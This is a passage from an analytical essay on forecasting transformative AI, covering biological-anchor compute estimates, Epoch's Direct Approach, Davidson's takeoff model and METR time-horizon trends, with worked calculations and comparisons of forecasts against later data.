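Critics reply that the estimate covers only nervous systems. Re-running evolution would also mean simulating bodies and the world around them, which could add many OOMs. Cotra acknowledged that the figure might be too low, for example because it leaves out the precursors of neurons. To compensate, Cotra didn't lower the median to account for ways engineers could improve on natural selection, such as using smaller populations and clearer signals of success than survival. Elsewhere in the report, Cotra expects a training environment to need much less compute than the model acting in it. That is plausible for a model the size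 of a brain, but much less so for a worm performing 10,000 FLOP a second, since even a crude simulation of the soil around it would need more compute than that.

The estimate based on evolution may also be too low because evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence doesn't show how many similar planets failed to produce it. If most failed, the expected compute needed to repeat the search is higher than the amount evolution used on Earth.

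These objections weaken evolution as an upper bound but change little else in the forecast. Even if all the compute requirements under the evolution hypothesis were out of reach this century, the median requirement would rise by only a tenth of an OOM, and the chance of arrival by 2100 would fall by about 5 percentage points. The objections matter more for someone who accepted the bound and therefore capped the probability of "never" at 10%, because they would now have less reason to keep it that low.

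### Do the anchors bear on the question at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole method. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he didn't trust the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. The amount of computation in a brain reflects how evolution happened to build it, and a machine that works differently could need far less, just as the date of the first aeroplane depended more on understanding flight than on matching a bird's muscles. The method also had a poor record. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, then revised the date to 2040.

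Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation where Cotra worked, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report didn't make. His other defence, in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that the anchors needn't resemble the way anyone will build AI. On this view, they only need to show that a certain amount of compute would probably be enough, and a better method would bring the date forward.

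This defence works reasonably well against Yudkowsky, who objected that AI could come much sooner than the report predicted. It would not work against someone who thought current methods might fail at any scale, because then the anchors wouldn't be bounds either. By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared, and progress had mostly followed measurable trends in compute and algorithms. Even so, Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would arrive before the 2050s has held up better than the report's median.

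### Which part of the forecast changed

In 2022, Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. The probability by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from about 50% to 60%. The main reason was a lower bar for the milestone. In 2020, Cotra had pictured AI doing nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022, it seemed enough for AI to automate most AI research, since it could then help to develop the rest. The lower bar made short horizons more likely because coding gives quick feedback. Cotra also gave significant weight to simply scaling up language models to around the size of a brain, and corrected an estimate of compute prices that had been nearly ten times too high.

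These changes moved probability from the middle of the distribution to its early part, without any new argument that very high requirements were impossible. If the reasons for expecting AI soon turned out to be wrong, Cotra expected to fall back on simple priors, with the probability climbing only very slowly from 60% to 75%.

The forecast's largest error was in the growth rate of effective compute, which had little to do with the anchors. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox, reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, whose efficiency improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. The median requirement is roughly twelve OOMs above the largest training run of 2020, and effective compute would take about 22 years to grow that much at the expected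 rate and 12 at the actual rate. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

The forecast was therefore overconfident at its early end, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher quoted by Astral Codex Ten, had pointed out one cause, which was that the model used single values instead of distributions for algorithmic progress and falling compute prices. Cotra spread the compute requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude but left almost no uncertainty in the growth rate that turned it into a date.

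### An upper bound from scaling laws

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to estimate the requirement without biology. They criticised Cotra's distribution for its width and for producing no intermediate predictions that anyone could check. Their method, the Direct Approach, starts from a scaling law, an equation fitted to the results of many training runs:

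L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. As both grow, the loss approaches E, the unpredictability of the text itself.

Halving the gap between L and E doubles how much text an ideal judge must read to tell the model's writing from a person's. Human judges need more text than an ideal one, so the method multiplies that amount by a "slowdown factor". It then assumes that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model is at least as competent as the scientists who write the real ones. The compute needed to reach that point is an upper bound, because a model might do excellent science without writing like a person, just as a Go program can play very well in an inhuman style.

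The method has two main unknowns, the length of text that must pass as human and the slowdown factor. Under the published scaling law, the gap shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.15, so

compute needed ∝ (length of text / slowdown factor)^6.5

Passing for ten times as long therefore takes 6.5 more OOMs of compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* took its estimates of the length and the slowdown from an internal poll. Its 80% range for the length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and its median slowdown is 53. The middle values imply a requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP, close to Cotra's median. Because the exponent is large, uncertainty in the two inputs produces an 80% range for compute about 18 OOMs wide, before any further adjustment. That is hardly narrower than the range Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised. They also described an experiment that could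 narrow the 18-OOM range, in which people read text a word at a time and say when they are 90% sure whether a machine wrote it.

Epoch AI then made two adjustments to the distribution. The first accounts for existing models not being transformative. Cotra had gradually reduced the probability of low requirements by hand. Epoch AI instead treated each past training run as a failed chance to produce a transformative model, which also lowers the probability of requirements just above the largest run. The second adjustment turns the upper bound into a central estimate by multiplying each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale by five-sevenths, a factor chosen by judgement. This moves the far tail most, so a requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰, while one of 10⁵³ becomes 10⁴⁵.

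With its latest published settings, the model gives a median of 2029, a 90th percentile of 2084 and a 91% chance of arrival by 2100. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) describes this kind of result as a forecast of an upper bound that assumes, among other conditions, that scaling laws continue to hold. The remaining 9% therefore leaves out most of the chance that scaling laws stop holding.

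### What outside readers found

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* varied the two unknowns in an earlier version of the model, which had a median of 2033. The exponent of 6.5 roughly indicates how far each change moved the centre of the requirement distribution, before the five-sevenths adjustment.

| Change | Shift in the requirement | New median |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor of 5–100 instead of 7–433 | +2.5 OOMs | 2039 |
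| Text ten times as long | +6.5 OOMs | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2–5 | +8 OOMs | 2076 |

The last 1.5 OOMs added to the requirement delayed the median by nineteen years, far more than the first 2.5 did, because the model limits how much of the world's income can go into a training run and how far algorithms can improve. Lowering the requirement had much less effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, since the model already assumes that existing systems have fallen short. Correcting errors in the scaling law moved the median of a related version from 2054 to 2044 and raised the chance by 2100 from 83% to 89%. All these tests move the middle of the requirement distribution as well as its tail.

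The growth inputs matter about as much. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* kept the requirement distribution but replaced Epoch AI's assumptions about spending and algorithms with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. With inputs from superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, the median moved from 2036 to 2065 and the chance by 2100 fell from 80% to 66%. With the experts' inputs, the median was 2052 and the chance by 2100 was 74%. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve by 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, less than half the pace that Astral Codex Ten reports for 2020 to 2025.

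With the superforecasters' growth inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%, for a milestone defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Slow growth in compute can't explain the difference, because the 53% already accounts for it. They must have doubted either that the model's compute requirement would be enough or that AI meeting it would transform the economy so quickly.

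## Does the tail decide how fast takeoff is?

Cotra's model turns a compute requirement into a date by assuming that people drive AI progress, however capable AI becomes. The Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023 at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, keeps most of Cotra's requirement distribution but lets AI speed up its own development. It forecasts the date of full automation and the length of takeoff. The tail of the requirement distribution affects the late percentiles of both forecasts much more than their medians.

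### How the Full Takeoff Model works

The model starts with the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A cognitive task is anything that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, so for a plumber, diagnosing a leak counts but turning the wrench doesn't. The model weights tasks by their 2020 economic value. It counts a task as automatable if organisations could profitably adapt their work to AI within a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone doing the task.

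Takeoff begins when AI could automate 20% of these tasks and ends when it could automate all of them. The effective FLOP gap is the difference between the training compute required at those two points, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, which puts the 20% threshold at 10³² FLOP, but anything from 1 to 8 OOMs seemed plausible to him.

The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests 5 OOMs. Comparisons of human brains suggest about 2 OOMs. A brain 10% larger goes with roughly 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 120 points, and a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute. If the easiest fifth of tasks needs only short-horizon training and the hardest tasks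 need long-horizon training, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.

The next step is to work out how quickly developers cross the gap:

growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of chip performance per dollar + growth of spending on the largest training run

Spending speeds up at what Davidson calls "wake-up", when AI could automate about 6% of tasks and investors recognize AI's value. After that, world spending on chips doubles about every three years, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. In a simple version without AI's own contribution, effective compute first grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, then by 0.4 once the share of chips stops rising. At those rates, crossing 4 OOMs takes about eight years.

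The full model adds automation. If AI does a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. With Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit output, this raises the maximum gain to 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies research output by between two and eight. Faster research improves algorithms and chips, which makes the largest training run more effective, so AI can do still more of the research. Automation also raises world output, which makes more money available for chips.

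In Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, the best-guess inputs give a takeoff of 5 years with this feedback and 14 years without it.

### Two requirement distributions compared

Each set of inputs gives one takeoff length, so Epoch AI, which coded the model, ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs to get a distribution. It then repeated the analysis with lower training requirements. Nothing else differs between the two analyses, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

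| Output | Median requirement about 10³⁶ | Median requirement about 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027 |
| Full automation, median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| Full automation, 80th percentile | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| Full automation, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
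| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

Lowering the median requirement by 5 orders of magnitude brings the 10th percentile forward by less than three years, the median by almost ten, the 80th percentile by 26 and the 90th by at least 45. If compute grew steadily and the two distributions had the same shape, every percentile would move by the same amount. In the model, growth before takeoff slows once developers can no longer gain quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. When the requirement is very high, much of the growth needed to reach it happens at that slower pace.

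Takeoff is also shorter when the requirement is low, for two reasons. Developers can still raise their share of the world's chips while they cross the gap, and the gap can't be very wide. If full automation needed only 10³¹ FLOP and the easiest tasks needed 8 OOMs less, AI would already have been doing much of the world's work in 2023. The model therefore redraws its inputs whenever they imply that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development, which lowers the median gap in the main analysis from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

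In both analyses, full automation by about 2030 has at least a 10% chance, and the median takeoff lasts a few years rather than a few weeks or decades. For tasks in AI research and development, the median falls only slightly, from 4.3 years to 3.7.

But whether takeoff is probably "slow" depends on which requirements are assumed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives this a 74% chance with the higher requirements and 49% with the lower ones.

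The second analysis shifts the whole distribution, so these results don't isolate the effect of the tail's shape. The 90th percentile for takeoff halves, but the median requirement also falls by a factor of 100,000.

The takeoff figures also leave out part of the tail, because they count only simulations that reach full automation by 2100. This excludes 11% of simulations in the main analysis. If all of these would have had long takeoffs, the median for the full set would be about 3.5 years instead of 2.9, but 12.5 years would be the 80th percentile instead of the 90th. The analysis with lower requirements excludes fewer than 10% of simulations, so the table may understate how much the slowest takeoffs differ between the two analyses.

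### Assumptions that shape the tails

Davidson raised Cotra's distribution of compute requirements by one order of magnitude, because automating all cognitive work is a higher bar than transformative AI. He also cut the probability that training needs more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. In 11% of his simulations, full automation doesn't happen by 2100. Requirements above evolution's compute can explain at most about 4 of those 11 percentage points. The other 7 or more must come from simulations where the requirement is lower than evolution's but growth is too slow to meet it by 2100.

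We can estimate the effect of the cut by assuming that AI never meets a requirement above evolution's this century. Putting back Cotra's 10% would raise the chance of no full automation by 2100 from 11% to about 17% and move the median about two years later. Removing the 4% would lower that chance to about 7% and move the median about one year earlier. The 90th percentile is more sensitive than the median. It falls in 2100 or later in the published results, but removing the 4% would bring it before 2100.

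The other inputs have bounded tails. Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value for each one. The simulation draws half its samples between the conservative value and the best guess and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. So no simulation can have a wider gap or poorer returns to research than the conservative values, even if such cases have some real probability.

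Correlations between inputs have the opposite effect, making extreme outcomes more common. If spending on algorithms grows slowly in a simulation, spending on chips tends to grow slowly too. Suppose three inputs each have a 10% chance of being very unfavourable. All three would be very unfavourable in one simulation in a thousand if they were independent, but in one in ten if they always moved together. Davidson thought the correlations were probably too strong, making extreme outcomes too common, while the fixed ranges made them too rare. Nobody knows how much these two errors offset each other.

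High requirements are also correlated with wide gaps. This correlation makes the slowest takeoffs slower, but it makes the latest dates earlier because, with a wide gap, AI can start helping with research long before it can do everything.

Davidson then adjusted the results by judgement, partly to allow for sudden jumps in capability and for delays in putting AI to use. The median takeoff rose only from 2.9 years to 3, but the 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20 and the 10th fell from 0.8 to 0.3. As with Lifland's forecast, most of the adjustment was to the tails, where the model was least informative.

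### Why feedback shortens the late end

Davidson compared the model's dates with Cotra's for three training requirements.

| Requirement for full automation | Gap | Requirement for 20% of tasks | Cotra's model | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 OOMs | 10³⁰ FLOP | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 OOMs | 10³² FLOP | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 OOMs | 10³³ FLOP | 2062 | 2050 |

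Raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ delays the date by 19 years in Cotra's model and by 12 in Davidson's. Feedback explains part of the difference, since AI that can do some of the research helps to meet the higher requirement. But the requirement for 20% of tasks also rises by only 3 OOMs, while the requirement for full automation rises by 6. This widens the gap between them from 3 OOMs to 6, so takeoff starts earlier than it would with a fixed gap. Davidson notes that these results are very sensitive to the size of the gap.

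The *Takeoff speeds report* has a more direct comparison, in which Davidson switched off the speed-up from automation. The speed-up shortened takeoff from 63.6 years to 15.7 in a scenario with long timelines, and from 14 years to 5 in the medium scenario.

A toy model of Davidson's helps to explain this. In it, progress through the gap is steady without AI's help, and with that help its speed is inversely proportional to the share of tasks still left to people. The last share f of the gap then takes f²/2 units of time instead of f, a speed-up of 2/f. The speed-up is 2.5 for the last 80% of tasks, close to the full model's result, and 20 for the last 10%.

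The toy model spreads tasks evenly across the gap, while in the full model each further OOM of training unlocks more tasks than the one before. With the best-guess inputs, AI can do half of all tasks at about 5 × 10³³ FLOP and needs only another 2.3 OOMs to do the rest. That is close to the opposite of a long tail of difficult tasks. Davidson thought that other curves would change the results "somewhat" but suspected that the width of the gap mattered more than the shape of the curve. A list of appendices still to be added to the *Takeoff speeds report* includes one on the curve's shape, with the question "maybe there's a tail of tasks?"

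Suppose the toy model has such a tail, so that once AI can do 20% of tasks, each further OOM of compute halves the share left, as in the earlier Pareto example. Suppose also that compute grows by 0.4 OOMs a year without AI's help. Going from 20% to 99.9% of tasks then takes 9.6 OOMs, or 24 years at that rate. If AI speeds up this growth in inverse proportion to the share of tasks left, it takes about 3 years. If something else, such as the time needed to run experiments or make chips, limits growth to five times the rate without AI's help, it takes 6 years.

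Strong feedback can therefore make even an endless tail of hard tasks pass quickly, but only while research keeps accelerating. The full model limits that acceleration. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research by about 100 times, and a shortage of compute for experiments can also slow software research. A lower limit on these speed-ups would make the hard tasks matter more to takeoff speed.

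### A wider gap can move the end date either way

In the model, widening the gap while holding the requirement for full automation fixed slows takeoff but makes full automation arrive sooner.

For example, suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁶ effective FLOP and full automation needs 10³⁶. Compute grows by 0.4 OOMs a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, then by 1 OOM a year because AI helps. If the gap between the 20% threshold and full automation is 2 OOMs, reaching the threshold at 10³⁴ takes 20 years and takeoff takes another 2. If the gap is 6 OOMs, reaching the threshold at 10³⁰ takes 10 years and takeoff takes another 6. The wider gap makes takeoff three times as long, but full automation arrives in 16 years instead of 22.

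Davidson therefore concluded that full automation will probably happen before 2060 unless both the training requirement is very high and the gap is narrow. In that case, AI would be of little use to researchers until it could almost replace them.

The result depends on knowing the requirement for full automation better than the requirement for 20% of tasks. If the 20% threshold is fixed instead, at 10³⁰ in the example, a wider gap delays full automation, from 12 years with a gap of 2 OOMs to 16 years with a gap of 6. Fixing the 20% threshold seems more relevant as AI starts to do real work, because people can observe which tasks it does but can only guess how much harder the rest are.

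If the gap is wide because hard tasks lack good data or organisations can't adapt to automating them, the same obstacles could also weaken AI's contribution to research. Changing only the gap in the model would miss this effect.

The model's curve causes a further problem because it sets the distance from about 1% of tasks to 20% at half the distance from 20% to 100%. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, while the 20% threshold stays at 10³². The gap between 20% and 100% grows from 4 OOMs to 7, so the threshold for the first 1% falls from 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10²⁸. Evidence about only the hardest tasks has therefore lowered the requirement for the easiest ones, which makes investors in the model ramp up spending sooner. Davidson expected the real distance from 1% to 20% to be at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. The model uses a smaller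 one because otherwise a wide gap would imply that existing AI could already do much more than it did.

### Which inputs matter most

Davidson moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed, and ranked the inputs by their importance for takeoff speed:

1. the training requirement for full automation
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much is lost when more researchers work in parallel
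4. how much software improves for each doubling of research effort
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. how far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run

The training requirement ranks first partly because its range is so wide. The ranking reflects both how uncertain each input is and how strongly the model responds to it, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the requirement's tail. Epoch AI itself calls the analysis "superficial".

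In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objects to changing one input at a time because inputs can depend on each other. For example, the gap can be wide only when the requirement is high. The reviewer asks for each input's effect averaged over the possible values of the others, and for the effects of pairs of inputs.

The same reviewer's most serious objection was that much of the evidence for the gap describes how AI improves within one kind of task, such as how much compute it takes to go from a weak Go player to a strong one. The gap depends instead on the difference between the easiest and hardest kinds of valuable work. Comparisons of brain size and IQ give at best a lower bound on that difference, because tasks that are equally hard for people can be very unequal for machines. The reviewer argued that Davidson should take roughly the largest of the lower bounds instead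 of averaging them. If language tasks span more than 4 OOMs, and tasks that need learning by trial and error add another 4, the full gap could exceed 8.

Davidson chose a smaller number, reasoning that a gap much above 5 OOMs fits badly with how quickly ability rises with brain size in people and chimpanzees. But Davidson's case for a slow takeoff includes a point close to the reviewer's: we could use evidence of a wide gap to argue that the training requirement is high, instead of using the training requirement to limit the gap. I find the reviewer's objection persuasive as far as the evidence goes, but it would lengthen takeoff only if the tasks that are hardest for AI also matter to the economy.

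The reviewer also questioned the model's assumption that better algorithms multiply compute by the same factor at every scale. One comparison found that transformers, the design behind current language models, had a larger advantage over an older design as training runs grew. The reviewer calculated that such an improvement would be worth about 150 times more at 10³⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁴. Improvements like this would shorten the late tail, because they would help most where the requirement is highest. Partly because of them, the reviewer expected takeoff to come sooner and go faster than the model predicts, despite thinking the gap was probably too small.

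One of Trent Kannegieter's five arguments for later median dates was that the model leaves out the quality of training data. In a discussion with Davidson about the *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Kannegieter agreed that breakthroughs in synthetic (AI-generated) training data would help, but the data would have to match the real world both in individual cases and in how often different cases occur. Davidson accepts that leaving out data could make the forecast wrong in either direction, depending on how quickly developers can produce more data.

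### How the inputs compare with events since 2023

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which uses data up to about the start of 2025, reports that effective compute was growing about 12-fold (1.1 OOMs) a year, compared with about 2.5-fold (0.4 OOMs) in the original interactive model. At the faster pace, developers would cross a 4-OOM gap in under four years even without help from AI. Investment also rose sooner than Davidson expected. In the median simulation, wake-up came in 2036, but companies were already planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI in 2025.

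The update also lowered the training requirement. It estimated that the best systems of 2024 used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development tasks. Following Davidson's curve from that point gives a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP for full automation, almost 4 orders of magnitude below the original best guess. In the interactive model, faster growth alone moves the date from 2040 to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moves it to 2032, and both together move it to late 2028.

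The lower requirement depends on an assumption about the hard tasks. If the systems of 2024 could automate 1% of research tasks and full automation needs 6 OOMs more, the requirement is 10³³ FLOP. The update's conservative scenario keeps the 1% starting point but widens the distance to 8 OOMs to represent a longer tail of task difficulty, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP. It also assumes slower growth in compute and algorithms, and it puts full automation in about 2035. The aggressive scenario assumes that AI could already automate 10% of research tasks and that the remaining distance is shorter, and it puts full automation at the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, that has not happened.

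Physical compute may not keep growing at this pace long enough to reach the highest requirements. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be possible by 2030. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, such a run would be equivalent to about 10³³ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. That is above Davidson's original threshold for 20% of tasks but 3 OOMs below the one for all tasks.

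Epoch AI also estimates that delays in moving data between chips would cap training runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP with current designs. Under that cap, a requirement of 10³³ effective FLOP would be well within reach, but one of 10³⁹ would need at least 7 OOMs from better algorithms unless engineers raised the cap.

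## Do forecasts based on the length of tasks AI can do escape the problem?

Forecasters who rely on brains and evolution have to guess how much compute a milestone requires, and they can't measure how close AI has come to it. In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can do. That length has grown at a fairly regular pace for years, so forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach a given horizon. But they still have to decide how long a horizon the milestone requires, and that is as much a guess as the compute requirement was.

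### How METR turns task lengths into a trend

The version of the test that METR used in early 2026 has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, which range from one second of human work to more than 20 hours. METR times skilled people on many of the tasks and estimates the length of the others. Each AI system then attempts each task, typically eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

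METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 50% and 80% horizons, the lengths of task at which an AI succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. Length means how long the tasks take people, and the AI may finish them much faster. If h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With a β of 0.6, roughly what METR's figures imply, its 80% horizon was only 1.2 hours.

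METR (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can do doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, with faster growth since 2024. Along with the 3.6-month doubling time of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best model of March 2025.

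If the doubling time stays at d months, the wait for a required horizon H is

months to milestone = d × log₂(H / h)

A forecast based on task length has the same form as the compute calculation. Requiring tasks ten times longer adds 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the current pace. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about the same for a model like Opus 4.6.

### Which horizon is long enough?

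AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, depicted AI taking over its own development during 2027. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replaced its forecasting model with the AI Futures Model. The new model's main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

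The model assumes that this takes a certain horizon at 80% success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, first set that horizon at three years of human work. Another setting was about 125 years, and Lifland wrote a justification for a figure of that size. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while engineers rely on years of unwritten knowledge about their code and colleagues. A forecaster who expects AI to struggle with this can compensate by requiring a much longer horizon on METR's tasks, even though nobody needs AI to do a 125-year coding project.

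A METR researcher thought both figures were far more than AI would need before experiments, rather than coding, became the bottleneck in research. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years. He cut the three years to one in April 2026 because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

METR's data can't show who is right, because at 2,000 working hours a year, even a one-year requirement is more than sixty times as long as the longest task in the March test. It's also unclear what a three-year horizon would mean in practice, since a person on a three-year project gets feedback and changes direction many times.

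### Why shortening doublings cap the wait

The effect of this disagreement depends on a second choice, which is whether each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the one before. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour, about where it stood in early 2026, and the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling takes r times as long as the previous one, the time for n doublings is

T = d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

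When r is below 1, rⁿ approaches zero as n grows, so T never exceeds d / (1 − r). If d is four months and r is 0.9, that limit is 40 months, and the horizon passes every finite length before then.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Years if each doubling is 10% shorter | Years if all are equal | Years if each is 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 11.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
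| 3 working years | 12.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 125 working years | 17.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
| 1 million working years | 30.9 | 3.2 | 10.3 | 60.0 |
| Longer than any finite horizon | no limit | 3.3 | never | never |

A forecaster might have a median requirement of 125 years and a 90th percentile of a million years. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the second requirement takes 45 years longer to meet than the first. If doublings stay equal, it takes 4.3 years longer, and if they shorten, less than five months. Shortening doublings therefore almost remove the tail that the requirement adds to the forecast. Even an infinite requirement, which would never be met on the other two paths, would be met in 40 months.

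The main uncertainty is then in r. An r of 0.95 doubles the limit to 80 months, an r of 0.99 raises it to 33 years, and at 1 there is no limit. If a forecaster gives a 30% probability to r being 1 or more, those cases will mostly determine the 90th percentile, however confident the rest of the forecast is.

The AI Futures Project's main reason for choosing an r below 1 is theoretical. If AI will one day beat people at coding tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some date, and steady doubling would never make it infinite. A commenter on the project's blog objected that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon might reach 10,000 years but would still be finite. The two sides mean different things by "horizon". For Kokotajlo, it is the task length beyond which we would do better to hire a person, and it becomes infinite once no such length exists. The commenter means the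 longest task that AI can finish reliably.

I think the theoretical argument works on Kokotajlo's definition, but it isn't enough to support the model. It implies that the trend must bend upwards at some point, but we can't infer from it when the bend starts or how sharp it is. The horizon could double steadily for another decade and then jump when somebody invents a new method. Kokotajlo also allows for this possibility.

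### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

The forecast published with AI 2027 used an r of 0.9 in one version of its time-horizon method. It forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, which is harder to reach than the Automated Coder because it must also be fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers. With median settings, the version with shortening doublings predicted January 2027, and the version with equal doublings predicted September 2028.

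A physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique in 2025, centrally objecting that the shortening curve had little empirical support and largely determined the answer. The forecast also depends little on today's horizon, because the curve reaches infinity after a fixed time. In the example above, cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 1,000, from an hour to 3.6 seconds, delays a one-year horizon by only eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last, but by 40 months if all doublings take the same time.

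In reply, the AI 2027 forecasters defended the curve but accepted several criticisms. They agreed that "exponential" was a misleading label for the version with equal doublings, because its horizon growth still accelerated once AI began helping with research. They also agreed that they should have explained where they had used judgement to adjust the fitted curve for when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and that their second forecasting method might be better without that curve. They awarded titotal $500 for finding errors. They did not accept that the model was too complicated, because they wanted a best guess for every factor that matters.

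The December model made larger changes, moving the forecast for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 at median settings. Its developers attribute about two of the five years to smaller speed-ups from AI's own help with research. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. They attribute roughly one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, to the compute that experiments need, and to new parameter values, mostly for the horizon trend. The median settings still assume that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, so none of the five years came from dropping that assumption.

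AI 2027 has a better record so far than that revision might suggest. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. This is evidence against a very long delay, but it doesn't test whether doubling times are shrinking, because forecasts with shrinking and constant doubling times differ little over a year or two.

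The recent data don't show which of the two curves is right either. Kokotajlo estimated a four-month doubling time in April 2026. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen to about 3.2 months by November, and METR's estimate of 3.6 months is halfway between that and no change. Kokotajlo has suggested that growth has also been faster since 2024 because companies rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and that they can't keep expanding it so quickly once it uses most of their training compute.

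### From hours back to FLOP

The AI Futures Model starts from task lengths, but it still contains a compute requirement. It uses the horizon trend only to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs, and Cotra's anchors could also provide that estimate. The model measures doublings of the task horizon in effective compute instead of months, so the choice of r sets the requirement.

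We can convert the earlier example into effective compute by assuming that it grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, the pace reported for early 2025. Reaching a horizon of 125 years then takes 3.1 OOMs more than today's models if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, 6.6 if all doublings take equal time, and 16.6 if each is 10% longer. The gap between the last two figures is larger than the gap between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses. Measuring task length gives forecasters a well-observed starting point, but plausible assumptions about how the doubling time changes can still spread the compute requirement over more than ten OOMs.

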